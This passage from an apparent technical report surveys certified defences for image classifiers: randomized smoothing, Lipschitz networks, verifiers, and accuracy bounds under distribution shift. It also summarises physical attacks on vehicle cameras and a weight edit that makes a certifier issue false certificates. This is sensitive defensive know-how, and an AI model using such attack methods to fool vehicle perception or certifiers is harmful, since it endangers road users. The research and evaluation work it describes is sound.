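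According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), a small pattern in the right place can cause a distance error, and fences or other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker. Limiting the size of the pattern therefore doesn't limit the size of the error. Existing patch certificates don't cover this error either, because they guarantee a label or a box in one image, not a distance calculated from two. Masking the pattern in both images might restore agreement between them, but if the pattern covers the back of a car, the masks also hide the surface whose distance the system needs. Bhupathiraju and colleagues instead propose checking how similar the competing matches are, so the system can recognise an ambiguous pattern and suppress the false distance.

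### Light and tape that affect the whole image

Many cameras combine several pictures taken with different exposure times into one, so that both bright and dark areas show detail. This technique, high dynamic range (HDR), assumes that the light stays steady between exposures. Domeke and colleagues broke this assumption with a pulsing light, which reached some exposures more than others.

Under the pulsing light, half the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and 33.7% of those from a Wyze security camera were at least 80% darker than under a steady light of equal brightness. The Wyze camera also switched on its own spotlight or infrared mode in all ten trials with the pulsing light, and in none of the trials with steady or randomly flashing light. Other cameras produced brighter images or lost contrast in only part of the scene. On a camera without HDR, 27% of frames were at least 50% darker than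 under steady light, but only 1% were at least 80% darker. The timing of the light therefore seems to matter most for HDR cameras, although strong flashing can disturb others too.

Domeke and colleagues then tested OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in a parked car. The area around a traffic cone was at least 50% darker in 23% of frames, and the display showed neither a planned path nor a warning that the path was blocked. They don't know which part of the software caused this. The source was only 3 metres from the camera, and simulations suggest the effect is weak in daylight and drops sharply beyond about 10 metres. A moving car on a bright day would be much harder to attack this way.

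*Invisible Perturbations* (Sayles, Hooda and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier light attack on cameras that record an image row by row. Rapidly changing light put stripes across the picture that people at the scene couldn't see, and the model gave the attacker's chosen label in up to 84% of cases. Masks can't hide stripes or darkness that cover the whole frame.

Tape on a sensor can also affect a large part of the image, because light from many parts of the scene passes through the tape. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes an attack by researchers from Munich that uses tape on a car's camera or its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The attacker has to touch the vehicle. Laskov gives no success rates, so his account doesn't show how reliable the attack is.

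### Does it help to close one route?

Defenders of patch certificates can reply that every guarantee needs a stated threat model, because an attacker who could replace the whole image could defeat any classifier. A certificate against 32-pixel patches also remains valid when someone discovers an attack that uses light.

They can argue, too, that blocking one kind of attack makes the attacker's task more expensive. If an attacker has n ways to reach the same goal, with costs c₁ to cₙ, the goal costs

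min(c₁, …, cₙ).

Blocking one type of attack raises the minimum cost of a successful attack only if that type was the cheapest, and only to the cost of the next cheapest. If a sticker costs 20 euros and the next cheapest option costs 500, a perfect defence against stickers makes an attack 25 times as expensive. But if a misleading written sign works just as well and costs 25 euros, the same defence adds only 5 euros to the cost.

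The argument is plausible for attacks with light or tape. A sticker can affect every passing car while the attacker is far away, whereas tape requires access to each vehicle and pulsed light requires equipment close to the camera, usually in the dark. The argument is weaker for written signs and striped patterns, which can be as cheap as a sticker and need no one to operate them. Patch certificates also rule out only some patch attacks. In the German road-sign tests, even the better network had no certificate for 40% of signs, and an attacker may be free to choose one of those. Stickers may not be the easiest option anyway, because they rarely worked on production cars.

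Adding different sensors can also make an attack harder, since the attacker may have to fool several at once. But *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, warns that attackers can exploit the redundancy that combined sensors are meant to provide, and supports this with a simulated attack that uses infrared light and false lidar signals together.

To test the cost argument directly, testers could give independent teams the same goal, such as making a car miss a stop sign, and let them choose any method. Some teams would face a car with a certified patch defence and others the same car without it. The testers would record each team's success rate, spending, time and need for access to the car. The defence would have raised the cost of an attack if it made teams fail more often or spend much more, but not if they switched to a written sign and succeeded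 as often without spending more. Incident reports from vehicle fleets could also help by showing which methods real attackers choose.

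## Which guarantees cover changes spread over the whole image?

An attacker who can send image files straight to a classifier doesn't need a patch, because faint changes to every pixel can also produce a wrong label. Certificates against such changes limit how far the whole image moves, not how much of it the attacker controls. The usual measure is the Euclidean distance. If δ₁, δ₂ and so on are the changes to the image's colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1, the distance is

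‖δ‖ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …).

A certified radius R guarantees the same label for every image less than R away from the original. Researchers can certify only small radii. A 224 by 224 image has 150,528 colour values, so changing each of them by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, moves the image a distance of 1.5.

### Adding noise and taking a vote

Randomized smoothing turns any network into a classifier with such a radius. It adds random noise to copies of the image, has the network classify each one, and returns the most common label. The noise in each colour value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the most common label, A, and p_B the probability of the runner-up, B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the label stays the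 same within

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because 90% of the curve lies below 1.28.

The proof uses only the two probabilities, so it has to allow for the least favourable network that could have produced them. Suppose the attacker moves the image a distance d in some direction. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, away from regions where the network answers A and towards regions where it answers B. The attack does most damage if flat boundaries at right angles to the move separate these regions, with A behind and B ahead. Only the noise along the direction of the move then matters. A's region ends at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) ahead of the original image, and the move brings the image d closer to that boundary. The probability of A falls to

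Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ),

and by the same reasoning the probability of B rises to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ).

A stays ahead as long as Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ, which is true whenever d is less than R.

If p_A is 0.9, the runner-up's probability is at most 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, the radius with σ at 0.5 is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. If the runner-up's probability is 0.05, the radius increases to 0.73. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no method can certify a larger radius from the two probabilities alone, although a particular network may be more robust than its certificate shows.

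More noise increases the radius for given probabilities, but it also makes the image harder to recognise, which lowers p_A. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images to reduce this drop. On ImageNet, they certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Clean accuracy fell from 67% to 57% to 44% as the radius grew, because larger radii needed more noise.

### What the samples cost

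Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies to choose the likely winner and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for p_A, then assumed that all the remaining probability belonged to one rival. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the winning label, the lower limit is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63 instead of 0.64. The chance that an unlucky sample makes the radius too large is at most 0.1%.

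Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. The number of noisy copies limits the certified radius, even if the model gives every copy the same label. With σ at 0.5, the largest radius that can be certified is about 1.2 for 1,000 copies and 1.9 for 100,000.

Choosing a label without calculating a radius needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of ImageNet pictures because no label had a clear enough lead. An attacker can exploit this by changing an image by almost the certified radius, which may make the vote so close that the classifier usually abstains. The certificate guarantees which label would win with unlimited copies, but a small sample may not be enough to identify it.

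Later researchers have tried to recover the accuracy lost to noise by first cleaning each copy with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that the diffusion model misestimates the noise, which harms the classifier. Training the classifier to tolerate the resulting errors gave the best certified accuracy reported at the time on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But noise still lowers accuracy considerably. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), the original classifier had 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet, while one smoothed version had a clean accuracy of 70.0%, 60.0% and 48.0% in its three settings.

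*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) made certification nearly ten times faster by estimating the effect of noise with a linear approximation of the network near the image. Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes nothing about the network, so a method that approximates the network also needs a proof that the approximation can't make the certified radius too large.

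### Networks built to change slowly

A network's Lipschitz constant L limits how far its list of scores can move for each unit of distance that the image moves. If the scores move a distance s, the gap between any two of them changes by at most √2 × s, which happens when one falls and the other rises by the same amount. A winning label with a lead of m is therefore safe within

R = m / (√2 × L).

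When L is 1 and the lead is 1, the radius is 0.71. Computing this certificate takes one run of the network and involves no sampling error.

Smoothing can be understood in the same way. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the probability of a label, changes by at most 1/σ for each unit the image moves. The gap between Φ⁻¹(p_A) and Φ⁻¹(p_B) therefore shrinks by at most 2/σ per unit, and dividing the gap by 2/σ gives Cohen and colleagues' formula.

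For an ordinary network, any limit that is easy to calculate is too high to be useful. The standard calculation multiplies the maximum factor by which each layer can stretch a distance, so 50 layers with a maximum factor of 1.2 give a limit of about 9,100. Many ordinary networks are also very sensitive in practice. In an example by Brau and colleagues, a 56-layer network gave a photograph's label a lead of 10.2, but moving the image a distance of only about 0.07 removed that lead. A Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same photograph.

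To keep L at 1, designers build every layer so that it can't stretch distances. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, and adjusted the training steps to keep the matrices orthogonal. They also replaced convolutions with a shift that moves some of the features by one position, so that neighbouring parts of the image can interact. They proved that if the image wraps round at its edges, the only single-channel convolutions that preserve distances exactly are shifts, with or without a change of sign. These operations allowed them to train networks with up to two billion parameters.

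Training on generated images has also raised certified accuracy. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, showed this on CIFAR-10 with LOT, an earlier Lipschitz network. For one size of LipNeXt, training on generated images raised certified accuracy from 73.2% to 79.2%. The table compares these networks with LiResNet and BRONet, two others from the same line of work, and with the original smoothing method. A radius of 0.14 is 36/255.

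| Images | Radius | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | LOT with generated images, 2023 | 81.4% | 69.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | LipNeXt with generated images, 2026 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | LipNeXt with generated images, 2026 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | BRONet with generated images, 2025 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | LipNeXt, 2026 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
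| ImageNet | 1.0 | LiResNet | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | LipNeXt, 2026 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | Smoothing, 2019 | 57% | 37% |

At a radius of 1.0 on ImageNet, the 2019 version of smoothing still certifies a far larger share of images than the best Lipschitz network. The smoothing figure comes from only 500 images, but the gap is much larger than the sampling error of about 4 percentage points. Lipschitz networks are more useful where a certificate must be computed quickly or can't depend on chance. Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates is too high for security-critical uses.

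Standard self-attention has no Lipschitz constant, because its output can change without limit relative to the change in its input. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Masking defences do not have this problem, and they achieve their best results with transformers.

### Exact and relaxed verification

A verifier takes a trained network, one image and a set of allowed changes, and tries to prove that none of those changes would alter the label. Exact verifiers write all the network's calculations as constraints and have a solver search for a change that produces a wrong label. With enough time, they find either such a change or a proof that none exists. But as of 2019, according to Cohen and colleagues, no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 neurons.

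Relaxed verifiers calculate limits that are easier to find but may be too loose. Interval bound propagation, the simplest of these methods, failed on the earlier example with two neurons, u = max(0, x + 0.2) and v = max(0, x), because it treated the neurons as independent. A verifier that keeps a linear formula for each neuron avoids this problem. For x between 0 and 1, both neurons return their inputs, so u − v = (x + 0.2) − x = 0.2, and the verifier can certify the prediction. When a neuron may be zero or positive, the verifier can use a looser linear limit or split the problem into two cases. Repeated splitting makes the answer more precise, but the number of cases can double with each split.

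α,β-CROWN, which combines linear limits with this kind of splitting, won the 2026 verification competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that eleven teams took part. There had been eight teams the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. For each set of problems, the organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool scored 100. A high score therefore means that a tool did well compared with the others, and it may still have left many problems unsolved.

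Competition problems often let each input value vary within its own range. This matches another common threat model, in which the attacker may change each colour value by up to a fixed amount. For changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Altstidl and colleagues reached 41.8% certified accuracy and 54.8% clean accuracy in 2023. They used a network designed to limit how much its output changes when the colour values change slightly, rather than a general verifier.

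### How far does a patch move an image?

A 32 by 32 pixel patch contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values. Changing all of them from 0 to 1 moves the image a distance of

√3,072 = 55.4.

This is the maximum, but the attacker can always move the image at least half as far, because every value is at least 0.5 away from one end of the range from 0 to 1. The patch can therefore move any image a distance of at least 27.7, whereas the largest radius in Cohen and colleagues' main ImageNet results was 3.0.

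A radius of 1.0 doesn't cover turning a single pixel from black to white, because that changes three colour values by 1 each and moves the image a distance of 1.73. An attacker who spreads a change of 1.0 evenly over the 32 by 32 patch can change each value by only 1/55.4, or less than 5 of the 255 steps in an image file. The certificate therefore covers a faint tint over that area, but not a sticker.

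With 100,000 noisy copies, smoothing can certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ, so a radius of 55.4 would require σ to be at least 14.5. Colour values run only from 0 to 1, so noise that strong would hide the picture. Smoothing with narrow bands can certify robustness to patches because it hides most of the pixels completely instead of adding noise to all of them.

### Rotation, blur and brightness

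Rotating a 224 by 224 image by one degree moves its corners by almost three pixels, which can greatly change many colour values even though the picture looks nearly the same. A more useful certificate would cover every rotation up to a stated angle. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier approaches to such changes. DeepG (2019) uses exact formulas for geometric changes such as rotation. TSS (2021) gives probabilistic guarantees based on how the network classifies randomly transformed copies of the image.

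The easiest case to explain is a brightness change, in which the attacker adds the same amount b to every colour value. The defender makes many copies of the image, brightens or darkens each by a different random amount, and takes a vote on the label. If the random amounts follow a bell curve with standard deviation 0.2 and the top label has a probability of 0.9, Cohen and colleagues' formula gives a radius of 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.26. This radius is the largest b the guarantee covers. A brightness change of 0.26 moves the image a distance of about 99, far more than any radius for arbitrary changes. The certificate can cover such a distance because the attacker controls only one number.

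The calculation works because the attacker's change and the random one add up to a single brightness change. This isn't exactly true if the software cuts off values below 0 or above 1, because darkening the image afterwards doesn't restore detail lost in white areas. Two bell-shaped blurs in a row also amount to one stronger blur, but the random amounts have to follow a different distribution because blur can't be negative. Rotation is harder because the software has to estimate colours between the original pixels after each turn, so turning an image by 10 degrees and then by 5 isn't quite the same as turning it by 15. A certificate has to allow for this difference. A deterministic method can instead find the range of values each pixel takes over a set of angles and give these ranges to a verifier.

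All these certificates depend on how well the formula describes the real change. Evening light, for instance, darkens some surfaces more than others and alters their colours, so a certificate for uniform brightness doesn't cover it.

### Changes described in words

Many important changes, such as a different shape or background, have no simple formula, so Yang and colleagues describe them in words. They use CLIP, a vision-language model that converts pictures and texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers scaled to length 1. To classify a picture, CLIP compares its embedding z with the embedding u of a text for each label, such as "a photo of a gyoza", and chooses the label whose u is closest in direction to z.

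To certify a picture of gyoza (dumplings) against becoming more triangular, the method uses one text for gyoza and another for triangular gyoza. The embeddings of these texts define a plane. The method splits z into a part of length r that lies in the plane and a remainder z⊥ at right angles to it. It then rotates the first part towards the second text:

γ(φ) = r (cos φ · e₁ + sin φ · e₂) + z⊥,

where φ is the angle and e₁ and e₂ are two directions in the plane, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. Along this path, the lead of one label over another is

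A cos φ + B sin φ + C,

where A, B and C follow from the embeddings. Solving for the angles at which the lead is zero gives the exact points where the label can change. In one example, the label stayed "gyoza" for the first 77% of the path and then changed to "samosa".

This proof covers every embedding on the path, but it doesn't show that a photograph of more triangular gyoza would have an embedding there. It uses CLIP's image network only to convert the original photograph into the starting embedding, and places no limit on how the network responds to a changed picture. It therefore gives no protection against an adversarial patch, which could move the embedding in some other direction.

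Yang and colleagues partly address this gap by allowing the true embedding to lie up to Δ away from the path. The label is still certain if its lead over every rival is greater than Δ × ‖u − u′‖, where u and u′ are the embeddings of the two labels' texts. But an embedding has length 1, so the lead cannot exceed ‖u − u′‖, and the bound certifies nothing once Δ reaches 1. They also assume that Δ is at least as large as the distance between any matching picture and text. The bound can therefore certify a label only if every matching pair has a cosine similarity above 0.5 (1 means that two embeddings point the same way). Yang and colleagues tested several values of Δ but did not estimate the true one for real images.

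The researchers checked their predictions against sequences of pictures. For each sequence, they compared the share of the path on which the label stayed the same with the share for a path fitted to the pictures' embeddings. For generated pictures of pets that gradually changed colour, the two shares differed by 6.9 percentage points on average, compared with 12.6 for an older method that blends the first and last pictures. For real photographs of aircraft from different viewpoints, the difference was 26.8 points. These photographs are also a weak test because the researchers used the vision-language model itself to put them in order. The proof applies only to embeddings, so the link between the certificate and real pictures depends on these limited experiments.

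### Valid certificates for wrong labels

The Shadow Attack, which Ghiasi and colleagues published in 2020, obtains valid certificates for wrong labels by making large changes to images that people don't notice. It works because Euclidean distance is a poor measure of how visible a change is. Brightening every colour value by 0.03 moves a 224 by 224 image a distance of 11.6, well beyond the usual certified radii, but most people would barely see the difference. If the network gives nearly all noisy copies of the altered image the same wrong label, smoothing correctly certifies that label as stable.

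A better certifier can't prevent the Shadow Attack, because the certificate is true. It guarantees that the original image has the same label if the attacker moved it by less than the radius, but the Shadow Attack moves it further.

### False certificates

Errors in a certifier's software can produce false certificates. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues found exploitable faults in the original software for GloRo, a method for training and certifying Lipschitz networks. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of test images of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance.

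Several certifiers of this kind can also overstate the radius because they use the power method, the most common way to calculate how far a layer can stretch distances. The power method approaches the right answer from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the radius too large. If the true constant is 2 but the program stops at 1.6, a lead of 1 gives a radius of 0.44 instead of 0.35. Gram iteration approaches the answer from above, so stopping early makes the certificate weaker but not false. Tobler and colleagues used it in a replacement certifier, which they formally verified, meaning that a computer checked a proof that the program is correct.

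That proof assumes exact arithmetic, but real networks round every result. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, showed that even the verified certifier can therefore issue false certificates. For three ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search of the certified test images found none at the radii normally used for these networks, from 0.141 to 0.3.

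An attacker who can alter the network's weights can make the errors much larger. Murray added one million to every value in the last hidden layer of a network for handwritten digits, then subtracted the effect in the next layer. With exact numbers, this makes almost no difference. But the usual 32-bit format stores numbers near one million in steps of about 0.06, so smaller differences are lost before the subtraction. The altered network's clean accuracy was 98.33%, compared with 98.40% for the original. The certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3, but Murray found attacks within that radius for 24 of them. A similar change to a CIFAR-10 network led to 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued. The true numbers may be higher because the search could have missed some attacks.

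Murray repaired the method by calculating how much rounding could change the scores at any point within the radius. The winning label's lead must cover both this error and the effect of the attack. The new certifier rejected every certificate that the search had shown to be false, and still takes only milliseconds per image. On most networks, it certified almost as many images as before. The drop was larger on CIFAR-10, but more precise measurements before deployment recovered most of it. A computer has checked the theory, but not the Python program used in the experiments. The program handles only fully connected networks, so it can't check LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues trained with 16-bit numbers. Brau and colleagues warn that such low precision makes LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant depend on rounding throughout training and use.

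Rounding also caused problems in the verification competition. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the stated limits. One tool could prove that no attack existed while another found one just outside the limits, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required the input to stay exactly within the limits. They still accepted small errors in the network's output, but no longer used these borderline counterexamples to penalise a tool that had proved no attack existed. Their reference program also rounds its results, so the rule makes decisions repeatable but doesn't settle every close case.

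Masking certificates are much less sensitive to rounding, because the model makes the same rounding errors on the clean and patched images once a mask hides the patch. But some GPU software adds numbers in a varying order, which can change the last digits of a score and occasionally give the same input a different label when the scores are very close. A defender can avoid this by using settings that fix the order of the calculations.

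## What do guarantees promise when the environment changes?

Suppose the developers of a plant-identification app tested it on photographs from June. A certificate for a labelled photograph from November is as valid as one for a June photograph, but the certified accuracy they measured in June may not hold for the November photographs.

They can deal with this by labeling some November photographs and counting the certificates again, or by proving a limit on how much certified accuracy can fall when the images change by a stated amount.

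### Fewer certificates in fog

In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) tested randomized smoothing, which gives each image a certified radius against small changes to all its pixels. They used CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, versions of two standard photograph collections with 15 kinds of artificial damage at five strengths. For each kind of damage, they averaged the radius over a sample of images, counting it as zero if the model mislabeled the image.

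Image damage can be grouped by the fineness of the patterns it mainly affects. High-frequency damage, such as pixel noise and JPEG compression, changes fine detail. Low-frequency damage, such as fog, frost and reduced contrast, changes broad areas. Blur and warping fall in between. On CIFAR-10, a standard smoothed model had an average certified radius of 0.461 on undamaged images, 0.435 under high-frequency damage, 0.353 in the middle group and 0.301 under low-frequency damage. Effects varied widely within the low-frequency group, where a change of brightness shrank the radius by only 5% and reduced contrast shrank it by 70%.

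| Images | Training | Undamaged | Average of 15 kinds | Frost | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | noise only | 0.461 | 0.363 | 0.347 | 0.187 | 0.137 |
| CIFAR-10 | noise and consistency penalty | 0.535 | 0.439 | 0.378 | 0.235 | 0.185 |
| CIFAR-10 | FourierMix and consistency penalty | 0.535 | 0.460 | 0.432 | 0.275 | 0.220 |
| ImageNet | noise only | 0.600 | 0.256 | 0.170 | 0.013 | 0.027 |
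| ImageNet | noise and consistency penalty | 0.736 | 0.395 | 0.245 | 0.013 | 0.039 |
| ImageNet | FourierMix and consistency penalty | 0.750 | 0.397 | 0.295 | 0.039 | 0.069 |

None of these certificates is false. In fog, smoothing issues fewer of them, with smaller radii. On ImageNet almost nothing is left.

Sun and colleagues blame the noise used in training. Natural photographs contain little fine detail, while random noise is equally strong at every scale. A network trained on noisy images therefore learns to ignore fine patterns and rely on broad ones, which fog disturbs. To test this, they added a single wave pattern to each image and varied how fine the waves were, keeping the distance between the original and altered images at 4. The average radius stayed below 0.3 for broad and medium waves and was much higher for fine ones.

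They also argue that the damaged images aren't simply too hard, because networks trained for accuracy on such images still classify them well. But for fog and contrast, good accuracy doesn't show that the certified radius could be preserved. If the contrast of every photograph falls to a fifth, two photographs that were a distance of 10 apart are only 2 apart, so a much smaller change can turn one into the other. The noise that smoothing adds stays equally strong and hides more of the picture. Some loss of radius under reduced contrast is therefore unavoidable, however the network was trained.

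The proposed remedy, FourierMix, splits each training image into wave patterns, randomly changes the strength and position of each, and blends the result with shifted or rotated copies. A penalty then discourages the network from giving different answers to noisy copies of the same image. On CIFAR-10, a simpler version of the penalty without FourierMix accounts for 0.076 of the 0.097 total gain in average radius across all damage. On ImageNet, it accounts for nearly all of the gain. FourierMix helps more against fog, but the radius there is still tiny, at 0.039. Adapting the finished network to 500 damaged images before certifying the rest slightly lowered the average radius.

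### Can a model learn what stays the same?

Sometimes the model fails because it has learned a shortcut. *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (Qiao, Yin and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a model that has to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The digits come in two colours. In training, each group usually has its own colour, and in the test the colours are swapped. A smoothed model got 21% of the coloured test digits right, compared with 72% on the same task without colour. Guessing would get about 50%, so the model was mostly relying on colour.

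Their defence, GLEAN, trains on several environments in which the shortcut works to different degrees. An encoder turns the image into a list of features. Training penalises the encoder if the best way to predict the label from its features differs between environments, which should push it towards the digit's shape. GLEAN then adds noise to the features and takes a vote, as in ordinary smoothing. The encoder has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so a change to the image can't cause a larger change to the features, and the radius certified for the features also holds for the image.

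The table compares GLEAN with standard smoothing on shifted test images. CelebA contains portraits, and DomainNet contains pictures in different styles and settings.

| Test images | Method | Accuracy at radius 0 | Certified accuracy at radius 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | standard smoothing | 18.1% | 8.6% |
| Coloured digits | GLEAN | 64.3% | 53.2% |
| CelebA | standard smoothing | 31.0% | 26.0% |
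| CelebA | GLEAN | 62.0% | 51.0% |
| DomainNet | standard smoothing | 33.0% | 25.0% |
| DomainNet | GLEAN | 63.0% | 43.0% |

The improvement is large, though every CelebA and DomainNet figure is a whole percentage, so the test samples may have been as small as 100 images. The theory guarantees less than these results might suggest. Qiao and colleagues prove that two images from different environments get the same label and radius if the encoder gives them the same features, but they don't prove that it will. They also assume that the true causes of a label predict it equally well everywhere, and a new environment could contain a shortcut that none of the training environments revealed. GLEAN's certificates are sound for each image, but the proof doesn't bound how many images in a new environment will get one.

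Neither study tested patches. For a masking defence such as PatchCleanser, clean accuracy on the new images would predict certified accuracy poorly, as it did on the German road signs. Fog might lower certified accuracy much faster than clean accuracy, because the network has fewer visible features to use when an object is both faint and partly masked.

A direct test is feasible. At the speed Zhou and colleagues report for PatchCleanser, one GPU can certify 2,000 images in about 1.6 hours. ImageNet-C has 75 combinations of corruption type and severity, so certifying 2,000 images from each would take about 120 hours.

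### A limit on the loss for a known shift

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on how far accuracy can fall, without using any images from the new environment. It measures the shift by the Wasserstein distance, written e here, which is the smallest possible average distance between paired images when every original image is paired with a shifted one that has the same label.

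The distance can describe a visible change, such as a colour shift. Kumar and colleagues choose one number each for red, green and blue, multiply each colour's values by 2 to the power of its number, and then divide the whole image by its largest value. The distance between the original and shifted images is the length of the vector formed by the three numbers. A shift of 0.2 in red alone makes red about 15% stronger before the division, and a shift of 1 doubles it.

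The defence applies a random shift of the same kind to every incoming image and classifies the result once. The three random numbers each follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The proof has three steps.

Take an image and its shifted partner, a distance d apart. The defence turns each into a cloud of randomly shifted versions, and the two clouds have the same shape with centres d apart. They differ most on the two sides of the midpoint between the centres. Each cloud has a share Φ(d/2σ) on its own side and 1 − Φ(d/2σ) on the other, where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The probability of any outcome can therefore differ between the two clouds by at most

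2Φ(d/2σ) − 1 = erf(d / (2√2 σ)),

where erf, the error function, is a standard way of writing the left-hand side.

A correct answer is one such outcome, so the chance that the model classifies the image correctly changes by at most this amount when the image moves by d.

The last step averages over all the pairs. The curve of erf flattens as d grows, so the average of its values is never more than its value at the average distance. The model's accuracy therefore falls by at most

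erf(e / (2√2 σ)).

With σ = 0.8 and an average shift of e = 0.2, accuracy can fall by at most erf(0.088), or 9.9 percentage points. A model with 90% accuracy on randomly recoloured test images will keep at least about 80% accuracy in the new environment. With an average shift of 1, the guaranteed accuracy drops to 43%.

The same average can hide very uneven shifts. If 90% of the images stay the same and the other 10% move by 2, the average is still 0.2. The chance of a correct answer on the shifted images can fall by up to 79 points, but they are only a tenth of the total, so overall accuracy falls by at most 7.9 points. For a given average, this bound allows the largest drop in accuracy when every image shifts by the same amount.

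Certification takes little compute. Kumar and colleagues computed certificates for a whole collection from 100,000 samples in about 25 seconds, with 99.9% confidence. In use, the model runs once per image, but it has to classify randomly recoloured pictures. A larger σ reduces the possible loss of accuracy but distorts the pictures more, which usually lowers the accuracy the guarantee starts from.

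For some changes, a better choice of randomness removes the loss completely by discarding the information that the change would alter. Kumar and colleagues rotated every hue by a random angle, with all angles equally likely, so an image whose hues have shifted produces the same range of random versions as the original. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was at least 87.9%, however large the hue shift. For colour shifts, they kept one of the three colours at random, rescaled it and set the others to zero, which guaranteed 87.1% accuracy for a shift of any size.

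### Black-box bounds

Kumar and colleagues' bound requires a known kind of shift and a model that randomises its inputs. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives a bound that works for any model, even when the kind of shift is unknown. It uses only the model's error rate on the original images and a measure of how much the two environments overlap.

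If P(z) and Q(z) are the probabilities of meeting the labelled image z in the old and new environments, the Hellinger distance H satisfies

H² = 1 − Σ √(P(z) Q(z)),

where Σ means the sum over all labelled images. H is 0 when the environments are identical and 1 when they have no images in common.

Weber and colleagues prove their result for any bounded measure of error. For the plain error rate, the proof can be much shorter. Let ε be the error rate in the old environment, ε′ the rate in the new one and ρ an upper limit on H. Sorting all the images into those the model gets right and those it gets wrong discards information, so the two environments can only look more alike afterwards. This gives

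√(ε ε′) + √((1 − ε)(1 − ε′)) ≥ 1 − ρ².

Now write ε as sin²a and ε′ as sin²a′. The left-hand side becomes cos(a′ − a), so the angle can grow by at most θ = arccos(1 − ρ²), and

ε′ ≤ sin²(a + θ),

as long as a + θ is no more than 90 degrees. Multiplying this out gives the formula in the paper.

A model with 90% accuracy has an angle a of 18.4 degrees. A distance ρ of 0.1 gives a θ of 8.1 degrees, so accuracy in the new environment is at least 80.0%. The guarantee falls to 67.6% at a distance of 0.2 and to 53.6% at 0.3. Weber and colleagues add a margin for sampling error when they compute the bound from a finite test set, so that it holds with 99% confidence. They applied the bound to a large ImageNet network, which earlier methods couldn't handle because those methods required information about how smoothly the network's output changes.

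The bound applies to changes in how often each kind of object appears. Suppose half the signs on a test route are speed limits and half are warnings, and on another route the split is 70 to 30. If the pictures within each group look the same on both routes, the Hellinger distance is 0.145, and a model with 90% accuracy on the first route keeps at least 74.7% on the second. If only the mix is known to have changed, measuring accuracy for each group and averaging the results in the new proportions gives a better estimate. The general bound is lower because it allows for every other change with the same Hellinger distance.

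Weber and colleagues also tested the bound on coloured digits, using a model that made no errors on the original colours. They replaced a growing share of the images with digits in swapped colours, all of which the model got wrong. For a model that starts with no errors, the bound allows an error rate equal to the share replaced, so this model reached the bound. No tighter bound is possible without more information about the model.

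### Patches and a changed environment together

Both kinds of bound also apply to patch certificates, because they work for any score between 0 and 1 and don't require the score to be ordinary accuracy. The following derivations are this report's own. For PatchCleanser, let

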